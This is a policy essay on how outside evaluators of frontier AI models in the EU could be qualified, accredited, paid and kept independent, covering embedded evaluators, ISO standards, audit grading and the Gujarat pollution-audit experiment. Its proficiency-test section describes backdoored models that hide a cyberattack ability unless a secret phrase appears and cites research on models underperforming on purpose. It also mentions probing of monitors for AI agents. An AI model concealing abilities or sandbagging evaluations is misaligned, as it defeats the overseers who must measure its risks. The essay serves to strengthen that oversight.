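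It is also unclear how to judge the experience of evaluators whose best work is confidential. A researcher who spends a year inside a lab may learn more than anyone else in the field but have no public work to show for it. The AI Office is considering special qualification tiers for embedded evaluators and asking whether a regulator should do the grading.

The workshop may also discuss which risks are suited to embedding evaluators in labs. Embedding probably adds most for loss of control, where much of the evidence is in training records and logs of internal use. For biological weapons, evaluators can learn most of what they need from a version of the model without refusals, the ability to fine-tune it and four uninterrupted weeks. A lab that offers embedding for one risk should not be able to use that to justify four-day tests of the others.

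Even for loss of control, a team that spends four months reading records and interviewing staff would still have to run model evaluations for its work to count under Appendix 3.5.

### The danger of thinking like the lab

Evaluators who work in a lab for months learn which tests its staff trust and which risks they consider far-fetched. They eat lunch with the people whose work they check, and may hope to work at the lab themselves. Even evaluators who don't want a job there can come to share the lab's assumptions, because those assumptions are often reasonable and the people who hold them know the model best.

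This matters because an outside check is most useful where the lab itself is wrong. Suppose a lab's own tests miss 20% of the dangers in its models. An outside team with little access misses 40%, but its mistakes are unrelated to the lab's, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. An embedded team with excellent access misses only 20%, but it has adopted much of the lab's thinking, so it misses 60% of the dangers the lab missed and 10% of the others. Together, the lab and the embedded team miss 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. The embedded team misses half as many dangers overall as the outside team, but it catches fewer of the ones the lab missed.

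The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly embedded evaluators come to agree with a lab. Some dangers are also visible only from the inside, so a team without access would miss nearly all of them. But the example shows why a lab should not replace its outside evaluators with embedded ones. The Forum's letter likewise treats embedding as a complement to other forms of oversight.

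The AI Office mentions rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods as possible safeguards. Both reduce the personal ties, but rotation also loses some of the knowledge that makes embedding worthwhile, since a newcomer may need weeks to learn a lab's systems. A less disruptive safeguard is for evaluators to write down, before they enter the lab, which dangers they expect and what evidence would worry them. If they later drop an item from that list, they should have to explain why in their report.

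## What standards and accreditation would have to supply

Under the Code, a lab judges for itself whether an outside evaluator is qualified, and the AI Office might not read its reasons until the model is on sale. For many other products, the EU verifies the tester's competence beforehand through a chain of checks that took decades to build. Those checks rely on things that do not yet exist for frontier AI.

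### The usual chain of trust

EU law generally requires manufacturers to have pressure equipment tested, usually with water, at no less than 1.43 times its maximum pressure, so a steel air tank designed for up to 10 bar must withstand at least 14.3 bar. A technical standard describes how to do the test. For the more dangerous kinds of equipment, the manufacturer must involve a notified body. An accreditation body checks that the notified body has suitable staff, instruments and procedures, and a member state then designates the notified body and informs the Commission. If a tank bursts, investigators can work out which of these checks failed.

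Accreditation bodies also need oversight. The German trade article *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung* explains that they work under Regulation 765/2008 and review each other through the European co-operation for Accreditation network. The regulation gives each member state at most one national accreditation body, which may not operate for profit or compete with the organisations it accredits. The other member states must accept its decisions.

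An accreditation covers only specific activities, known as its scope. A laboratory accredited to test child car seats cannot use that accreditation to vouch for brakes. The regulation also covers voluntary accreditation, so a national body could in principle accredit an organisation to test foundation models even though no law requires it.

The accreditation body assesses applicants against an international standard for their type of work. Four of these standards are relevant here:

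| Standard | Who it is for | What they deliver | Possible use for foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | A measurement and its uncertainty | Model evaluations |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | A professional judgement after an examination | Reviews of a lab's safeguards or records |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | A certificate that a product meets set requirements | Certificates for models, once someone has set the requirements |
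| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | A certificate that a company has suitable procedures for managing AI | Checks of how a lab is organised |

ISO/IEC 42006 is the only one of these standards written for AI, but it is probably the least useful for finding dangerous abilities. A lab could have excellent procedures for planning and approving tests and still overlook what its model can do with a computer virus.

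ISO/IEC 17025 comes closest to what Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires. Under this standard, a laboratory must show that its methods suit their purpose, estimate the uncertainty of its results and, where possible, compare those results with other laboratories' results. It may use its own method if it validates that method, for example by testing it on samples whose properties are known. An evaluator could similarly test a method on a model whose abilities are known.

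### What the AI Act demands of notified bodies

Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help to design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. The article also requires suitable cybersecurity, confidentiality rules and, in most cases, liability insurance.

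Article 31 requires a notified body to have "sufficient" permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and computing, and the Act's requirements. The body may subcontract work, but its own staff must be able to judge the result. The same rule would suit audit firms that want to work with specialist evaluators. A firm should not endorse the specialists' findings if its own staff cannot tell thorough elicitation from a poor attempt.

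Article 31 is stricter than the Code on independence but vaguer on expertise. It does not specify how many staff are sufficient or what background they need, whereas the Code lists indicators such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience. On independence, a consulting firm that helps other companies adopt a lab's models might meet the Code's definition, but it would be unlikely to pass Article 31 if the article were extended to foundation models. The article currently applies only to bodies that assess high-risk systems.

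### How far Europe has got

In May 2023, the Commission asked for European standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. It announced the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Providers of high-risk systems who follow the standard are presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. EN 18286 does not specify how to test a foundation model, and a lab cannot use it to show compliance with Article 55.

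According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU postponed the high-risk requirements partly because the standards were late and partly because member states were slow to set up their authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if more standards are late.

How the standards are developed is also in dispute. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency would matter even more for a standard on frontier models, because the people who know enough to write one often work for the labs or used to.

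Designation of notified bodies has also been slow. In March 2026, the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess three kinds of biometric AI, including emotion recognition, and described itself as the first certification body with this accreditation. But a member state must still designate it, and Biometric Update reported in October that neither DEKRA nor its competitor BSI had announced a designation. BSI therefore runs its biometric assessment as a pilot to help companies prepare for the real one. Bodies that assess medical devices face similar delays, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*.

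The Digital Omnibus, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), tries to speed up designation. Where the product legislation allows it, a body can submit a single application for designation under both that legislation and the AI Act. Existing notified bodies for products such as lifts must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. They can assess AI in those products before then if an authority has checked their independence and competence against the main parts of Article 31.

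The Omnibus also usefully lets the Commission withdraw a task with immediate effect if a notified body does the work inadequately, though this applies only to the few assessments that the AI Office must delegate to such bodies. The Code gives the AI Office no comparable power over an evaluator that a lab has hired, and allows it only to object to the lab's choice.

### Where the chain breaks for frontier models

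With a settled test method, two competent evaluators testing the same model should get roughly the same result. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She added that results vary more for a whole system than for a model, and more still when several systems interact.

Certification companies have the same problem with simpler AI. The German company TÜV SÜD acknowledges that few established procedures produce test results it can use for conformity assessment. It has therefore teamed up with QuantPi, whose software tests AI systems without access to their internals and gives statistical guarantees about their behaviour. This may work well for a machine that has to recognise people in a known factory, but it is less reassuring for a chatbot, because somebody who wants to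 misuse it will look for situations the tests left out.

The guidance that government institutes agreed on in 2026 helps somewhat. According to the UK AISI, it covers how to define an evaluation's aim and choose suitable benchmarks, and it complements NIST AI 800-2, from the US standards agency. The UK AISI also reports that the institutes want evaluators to describe each evaluation separately and include estimates of uncertainty. If evaluators follow this advice, readers can see why two results differ, though they may still not know which one to believe.

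The voluntary standard AEF-1 is narrower still, since it mainly covers the conditions under which evaluators work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the standard's conflict-of-interest rules as full of loopholes.

Frontier AI also has no accepted pass mark. The air tank must withstand 14.3 bar, but nobody has decided how often a model may break into a simulated company and still be sold. Article 55 contains no such figure, and the Code lets each lab define its own acceptable level. A product certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 would therefore have nothing to certify a model against.

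A testing laboratory can be accredited to measure something before anyone has agreed on what result is acceptable. A medical laboratory, for example, can measure a patient's cholesterol accurately and leave the doctor to decide on treatment. An evaluator could likewise be accredited to measure what models can do in a cyberattack while the AI lab and the AI Office argue about how much capability is acceptable. This is a good reason to start with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, and leave certificates for models until later.

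The speed of AI progress is harder to accommodate. Accreditation bodies normally work in cycles of up to five years, with a visit at least every two years. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold between visits two years apart. An evaluator's tests could be demanding at the first visit but produce meaningless results for more than a year before the second.

Accreditation bodies already have a partial solution, the flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change its methods or add similar ones without asking permission each time, as long as it validates them and keeps records. Evaluators would need this freedom because a fixed list of approved tests would soon be out of date. But the accreditation body would then have to judge how well an evaluator develops new tests, which is much harder than checking whether it follows existing ones. It would need assessors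 who understand frontier evaluations, and would probably have to find them in the same few dozen organisations it would be assessing.

### The AI Office's scoring system

Without waiting for a standard, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence at its online workshop on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's report on the workshop, published on 21 October, summarizes the proposal and participants' responses to it.

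The summary mentions two qualifications: knowledge of the risk concerned and the skills needed to evaluate models for systemic risks. It also requires evaluators to be independent, meaning free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. These criteria closely follow the Code, but the score is new and could show how well an evaluator meets each of them.

Participants from 19 organisations gave mostly positive feedback but also raised concerns, asked for clarification of the scoring system, and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. These points are difficult because the Code does not specify what share of its income an evaluator may earn from one lab. The AI Office responded during the workshop and again in the October report, which it described as its current view and said may change as the field develops.

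The European Commission limited the workshop to evaluators that labs engage, so the proposed requirements do not apply to the scientific panel or to the Commission's own experts under Article 92. An organisation with a low score could in principle still work for the Commission if it met the separate rules for those experts.

A score gives more information than a yes or no, but it can hide a serious weakness. If one evaluator scores 90 out of 100 for qualifications and 30 for independence, and another scores 60 for each, both average 60, although the first may be too close to the lab for anyone to trust its findings. The Code requires evaluators to be both qualified and independent, so the AI Office should set a minimum for each and not let one compensate for the other. It should also score each risk separately.

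The summary describes the aim as developing and communicating "(parts of)" a scoring system, which may mean that the AI Office will keep some details secret. Secrecy would make it harder for evaluators to collect the right credentials without improving their work, but it would also make it harder for new organisations to learn how to qualify.

Even without legal force, a score could affect which evaluators get work. The AI Office judges whether labs comply with the Act, so few labs would want to explain why they hired an evaluator with a poor score. Regulation 765/2008 requires member states to let applicants appeal accreditation decisions, but an evaluator with a low informal score might have no decision to appeal, even if it lost most of its customers because of the score.

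In March 2025, Soder and Oueslati proposed that the AI Office run a clear accreditation scheme for its Network of Evaluators, covering competence, independence and organisational integrity. Evaluators currently join the network by consenting to it when they take part in one of the AI Office's workshops, so membership does not show that an evaluator is competent.

The AI Office may go further in this direction for embedded evaluators. For the January 2027 workshop, the European Commission treats the criteria discussed in July as a baseline and asks what else embedded evaluators should have to show.

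### Grading the audit and checking the auditor

Scores and accreditations describe the evaluator, but even an excellent evaluator can do little if the lab gives it four days. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose grading each audit. Their four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly speak about a particular system.
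- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less trust in the company's own statements and a broader look at the company as a whole.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. The levels would make it harder for a lab to present a short test as a thorough audit. But they were designed for audits of whole companies and would need some adaptation for the Code's model evaluations.

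The levels also come with an expiry rule that would suit the Code. Auditors would state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and a conclusion would lapse automatically once one of its assumptions no longer held. For example, if an evaluator had tested a model without internet access, its conclusion would lapse when the lab connected the model to the internet. This would work better than a fixed-term certificate, such as those the AI Act allows for high-risk systems, which can remain valid for four or five years unless withdrawn earlier.

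Brundage and colleagues also want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards, but the body could work at the pace of the private sector. Auditors could obtain different tiers of certification, with endorsements for their specialities.

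Such a body would not have to take many specialists away from their other work. The rough estimate of 128 outside evaluations a year was based on 16 person-weeks for each, so repeating 6 of them in full would require 96 person-weeks, or about two people working full-time. If the 6 were chosen at random, every evaluator would have a reason to be careful. Both specialists would have to be among the best in the field, and the labs would have to give them access to the same version of the model that the original evaluators tested.

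According to Jefferson Public Radio, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit and require labs to embed evaluators.

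A registry would at least show how many evaluators there are and what they work on. But unless someone also tests the evaluators, as accreditation would, a lab could hire a registered one and still get poor work. The AI Office could accept Californian registration as one piece of evidence, but it would still have to judge whether the evaluator met the Code's requirements.

In the Californian debate, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also argued that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggested that evaluators share their results so that others can judge their quality. That would be cheaper than setting up a new authority, but it would work poorly for evaluations of biological weapons, where the most important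 details are too dangerous to publish.

### An accreditation scope for a cyber evaluator

Imagine a small company that wants an accreditation for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Its scope might look like this:

| Part of the scope | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Risk area | It can measure how well a model attacks company networks without human help. The scope excludes power stations and the help a model gives to inexperienced attackers. |
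| Methods | It can build simulated networks, fine-tune models, write scaffolding and check transcripts for errors and cheating. It continues its runs until the results stop improving or reports that they had not. |
| Staff | It employs two people with experience of breaking into networks for clients, two who have elicited abilities from large models, and a statistician. It reports when any of them leaves. |
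| Security | It runs attacks on isolated machines, vets its staff, logs all use of models without safeguards and has rehearsed what to do after a leak. |
| Proficiency | It passes a blind test every six months. |

The exclusions matter as much as the rest of the scope. A lab could not use this company's report to show that its model cannot help a beginner, because that would require a study with human participants. A flexible scope would let the company build harder networks as models improved, but the company would need a new assessment before it tested attacks on power stations.

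Most of the table describes what the company has and promises to do. Only the blind test shows whether it can find something that an AI lab has missed. Testing laboratories in other fields regularly take such tests, in which an organiser sends them samples whose contents it knows and they report what they find. ISO/IEC 17025 calls for laboratories to take part in these comparisons where suitable ones exist.

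For the cyber evaluator, the organiser could prepare 15 small models. Ten can carry out a certain attack but have been trained to fail unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The other five cannot carry out the attack. The evaluator has four weeks and may fine-tune the models, but it does not know how many have the hidden ability. To pass, it must identify at least eight of the ten and wrongly flag no more than one of the five.

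If an evaluator detects each hidden ability with probability *p*, its chance of finding at least eight out of ten is:

45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

A good evaluator that detects 90% of hidden abilities would have a 93% chance of finding at least eight, while a poor one that detects half would have only about a 5% chance. If the test used a single model, the poor evaluator would pass half the time, so the organiser needs a fairly large set. The set also needs the five harmless models, because otherwise an evaluator could pass by reporting hidden abilities in every model.

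If the good evaluator wrongly accuses a harmless model 5% of the time, it has about a 91% chance of passing both parts, so roughly one good evaluator in eleven would fail through bad luck. The organiser should allow a second attempt with new models. Even with two attempts, the poor evaluator would have at most about an 11% chance of passing.

The earlier experiments on models that underperform on purpose suggest that such a test is possible and would reward skill in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also improve models that are not underperforming on purpose, so the organiser would have to check how much it improves the harmless models before setting the limit on false accusations.

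A planted flaw may still be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and small models may behave differently from frontier models. The organiser could therefore add a real model whose abilities are known. GPT-6 Astra would be a good choice, because it typically needed more than 40 hours to break into Zero Energy. An evaluator that stopped after a day would probably report that the model could not break in. OpenAI would have to provide the model under another name, and the organiser would need a similar but unpublished network so that nobody could look up the answer.

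The test would be even better if the evaluator did not know it was being tested. People work more carefully when they know they are being checked, and the test should measure their ordinary work. A lab could help by submitting one of the organiser's models as its own.

### The risk of shutting out newcomers

Rules written early tend to suit existing organisations. The AI Office had good reason to invite experienced evaluators and influential authors to its July workshop, but the invitees also have an interest in criteria they already meet. A group of talented hackers without degrees or publications had little chance of being invited.

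Newcomers also face a circular problem because they need a record of good evaluations to qualify and access to frontier models to build that record. Work they did under confidentiality agreements may not count. Fixed costs such as secure machines and insurance are harder for a team of five to afford than for an audit firm with thousands of employees.

Strict accreditation rules could even reduce the number of models that outsiders test. If an accreditation scheme excluded three of the six biology teams in the earlier estimate, the share of requests that fail would rise from less than 5% to 28%, and more labs could use the Code's exemption. Their models would then reach the market without any outside evaluation for biological risks.

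This would be worthwhile if the excluded teams were bad enough to give false reassurance, but a mistake if they were good at finding dangerous abilities and only lacked the right certificates. The AI Office cannot use a list of degrees and publications to tell which is the case, so the blind test should count most in the score. A team of self-taught hackers that finds nine of the ten hidden abilities has shown more skill than a well-known institute that finds four. Both should have to meet the security and independence requirements.

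New auditors could start with provisional accreditation for one risk and work alongside an experienced team, much as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits. Soder and Oueslati propose grants and competitions, which could pay for secure machines and taking the blind test.

The Code requires labs to give outsiders free access to their models after release, which offers newcomers another way to gain experience. If labs demanded full accreditation for this access too, newcomers would lose one of their few chances to show what they can do, so the AI Office should insist that the criteria for access stay broad.

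## Who pays the evaluators and how independent they can be

A blind test can show whether an evaluator can find a hidden ability in a model, but not whether it would report that ability to a lab whose next contract it needs. The Code rules out evaluators that depend on the lab financially, operationally or through its management. Many ties between evaluators and labs are looser than that, and evaluators acquire some of them along with their expertise.

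### Why experts have ties to the labs

People who learned about frontier models by working at a lab may own shares in it, have friends there or hope to return. Robin Bloomfield told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably had some contact with the labs. If so, a rule that excluded everyone with such ties would also exclude many of the best evaluators.

According to NPR, METR disclosed in one report that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff, and that some of the people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR also acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Its new conflict-of-interest policy is meant to balance the skills an evaluation needs against the possible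 bias of the people who have them.

An evaluator's hopes of a future job at a lab are harder to deal with than past employment there. Bak-Coleman points out, citing METR's own disclosures, that one of the evaluators in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist in the AEF-1 standard covers only staff who work for the lab or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so METR could truthfully answer "No". The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

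### Donations, fees and free computing

METR relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. Apollo Research, by contrast, generally charges a market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It does not accept fees that depend on the result, or grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it excludes staff with a financial interest in a lab from evaluating that lab.

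Apollo's approach looks less independent, but an outsider who knows the fees can compare them with its total income. METR's dependence is harder to measure because the labs give it large amounts of free computing, and no donor could buy it access to an unreleased model.

Other professions typically treat an auditor's independence as threatened once a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees, according to Brundage and colleagues. An evaluator that works only for frontier labs and earns the same from each would need at least seven of them to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. The drafters of the Code expected it to cover 5 to 15 providers, so a specialist evaluator would have to work for nearly all of them. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. An audit firm with thousands of other customers would easily meet the limit, even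 if it knew much less about how to test a model.

Donations cause their own problems because few donors pay for this work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that labs publish with new models. The labs did 68% of these evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several labs' reports, and their funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

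*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that some billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities behind the evaluators, and asks whether anyone would accept the same arrangement for oil or tobacco. Other critics object to the donors' beliefs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that they have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and whose donors often worry about human extinction.

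These two criticisms suggest opposite biases. A donor who owns shares in a lab may prefer reassuring findings, while one who fears extinction may prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman does not accuse any donor of changing a result, and is more concerned with whether the public has good reason to trust the evaluators. METR's conflict policy uses a similar test, whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

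### Influence without buying a verdict

If honest evaluators differ in how strict they are, a lab can get a milder report by hiring the one whose past reports were the mildest. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared this to the bond ratings market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. Illinois's new audit law does not prevent this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that large developers must "annually retain a third party" for the audit, which lets them choose the auditor. The Code also lets developers choose who evaluates their models.

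The lab also has a large say in what the evaluator examines. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company arranged outside tests of GPT-5 in areas such as deception and cyberattacks. OpenAI gave testers selected results from its own tests and early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards. This access was generous by the standards of the field, but the company still decided which results the testers saw. A deadline can also narrow the scope, as when SecureBio cut back its assessment of Astra to fit into a few days.

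Control over publication matters most when a lab hires several evaluators. If the lab publishes two favourable reports and keeps a third confidential, the public gets a false impression even though both published reports are accurate. Brundage and colleagues found that labs and evaluators usually negotiate each contract individually and under strict confidentiality, and that the public sometimes does not learn who the evaluator was.

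The prospect of renewed access probably influences evaluators most, because it affects even those who take no money. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said they had to be careful if they wanted the labs to invite them back. She wondered what they were leaving out as a result. Her account is second-hand and she named no evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo Research, describe the same pressure.

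An evaluator can have a close relationship with a lab. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR announced seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and internal systems. An evaluator that fell out with a lab after the first of seven such projects would lose the other six and much of what it could learn about the newest models.

### The Gujarat experiment

It is usually hard to tell whether such pressures change what auditors report, because nobody knows what an unbiased auditor would have found. Pollution is an exception, since a second team can measure it again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India.

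Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they chose and paid. The auditor's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the factory and the regulator.

Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the formal safeguards were strict. Team members needed specified degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost about 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

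The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
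- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

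Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, presumably because the auditors thought suspiciously clean readings would attract more attention. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the pool paid them than when the factory did. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

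About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations.

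The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not isolate the effect of each, though other evidence in their data suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the measurements. Repeat measurements do little if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency then still attracts clients. And a randomly assigned auditor will still skip steps if the fee does not cover the work.

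### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors had degrees, certificates and a limit on how long they could serve one client, yet many still filed false reports, which is a reason not to rely on accreditation alone. But the size of the improvement in Gujarat is a poor guide to how much AI evaluations would improve, because the misconduct there was much cruder than anything critics have alleged against AI evaluators. There is less room for improvement when an evaluator softens its wording than when an auditor never takes a sample.

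Gujarat's fixed fees from a pool would be easy to copy. Repeat evaluations are also feasible, but repeating 20% of them, as in Gujarat, would take more than the two specialists in the earlier proposal for an auditor of auditors. Of 128 outside evaluations a year, 26 would need repeating. At 16 person-weeks each, that is 416 person-weeks, or about nine people working full-time.

Paying for accuracy is riskier. In Gujarat, the auditors and the team that rechecked their work measured the same pollutants with the same equipment. Two AI evaluators can honestly get different results, and the higher score is often more accurate because poor elicitation lowers scores. Rewarding agreement would penalize a team for finding an ability that the second team had missed. It would be fairer to cut an evaluator's pay only if the repeat evaluation, with the same access and time, found a danger that the first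 had not reported.

Random assignment is the hardest part to transfer because it needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had such a pool, since any certified team could measure sulphur dioxide. In the first year, 42 auditing firms worked at the factories in the experiment, and the new system had more volunteers than it needed.

The earlier estimate was that frontier AI would need only six biology teams, with two or three busy at any time, and fewer may exist. If the leader of one free team recently left the lab and a competitor has invested in another, the lottery may have only one candidate.

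The teams would also differ in skill. Suppose two of the six would find 90% of a model's dangerous abilities and the other four only 60%. A randomly assigned team would find 70% on average. That is better than the 60% a dishonest lab would get by deliberately hiring a weak team, but worse than the 90% an honest lab would get by looking for the best one.

### Who should assign and pay

A regulator or independent fund could choose evaluators on their merits instead of by lot. The lab would lose its influence over the choice, and the strongest teams could be assigned the models that are hardest to evaluate. But the regulator or fund would need to know which teams were strong, and the blind tests described earlier would help with that. Labs would also want a veto on security grounds, and with enough vetoes a lab could still end up with the evaluator it wanted. To avoid this, labs could object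 to names on the full list once a year, before anyone knows who will test which model.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Each leading lab might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which the paper estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

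The sums look sufficient. If eight labs each paid the lower amount, they would provide $80 million a year. Employing the 96 people estimated earlier, a number that allows for busy periods, would cost about $48 million even if everyone earned METR's highest advertised salary. That would leave $32 million for computing, new tests and overheads.

A lab can stop paying into a voluntary fund after a report it dislikes. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but the EU would have to legislate for it. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This works well for boilers but is harder for AI, as Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge, because one failure could cause damage around the world at the same time.

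Neither a fund nor a levy would remove the other influences on evaluators. METR takes no fees from labs but still has reason to stay on good terms with them, because it needs access to their models. The fund would therefore have to negotiate access as well as pay for the work, so that a lab could not deny access to one evaluator without damaging its relationship with the fund.

### Cooling-off periods, rotation and disclosure

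Cooling-off periods, during which people may not evaluate a former employer, are standard in finance. In a small field, a long one could exclude the people who know a lab's models best. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent lab employees do narrow technical tasks on an audit but not lead it. They also recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the lab, although people who have left a private company often cannot sell their shares quickly.

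If evaluators were banned from joining a lab for a year after testing its models, someone who had tested models from every leading lab could not work for any of them during that year. This would discourage candidates who already earn less than they could at a lab. A milder rule would require evaluators to report job talks immediately and leave the evaluation concerned. Apollo Research already does this for financial interests, and a job offer is arguably a larger interest than a few shares.

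An evaluator's ties to a lab's competitors need rules too. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators in November 2026. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from doing the evaluation. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluation could let a specialist with a conflict help design the tests but not write the conclusions.

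Rotating evaluators would do little on its own. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but the factories picked each new auditor and could look for another lenient one. Koivula and Tlaie combine rotation with a fund that chooses the evaluator. This is more promising, though each new evaluator would still need weeks to learn how a lab works.

Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy and does not reduce the number of evaluators. But readers can't tell how much to discount a report whose author was discussing a job with the lab. Disclosure would be more useful to the AI Office, which could consider these details when scoring an evaluator's independence.

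Using several evaluators for each model makes it riskier for any of them to leave something out, because another may report it. This works best if their money comes from different sources, for example fees for one and donations for another. But they may all fear losing access to the same lab. Using two evaluators for every risk would also raise the earlier estimate from 45 full-time people to about 90, so it would make sense to do this only for the most capable new models.

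### Whether paid evaluators are better than none

Gujarat's old audit system is an argument against having clients pay their auditors. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. If regulators came to trust evaluations of AI models as little, the money spent on those evaluations would be better spent on the regulator's own staff.

In March 2026, METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking parts of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar result from OpenAI. Both labs could fix these problems without delaying a product, so the findings do not show that METR would be as frank about a danger that might stop a release. Still, the public would have learned less if METR had refused all work that depended on the labs' goodwill.

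An evaluator too timid to report everything it finds can still help. In the earlier example, the lab's own tests missed 20% of the dangers, and an outside team reduced this to 8%. If the outside team withheld half of what it found, the combined miss rate would still be only 14%. But the benefit would disappear if the lab treated a clean report as a reason to test less or to narrow its safety margin.

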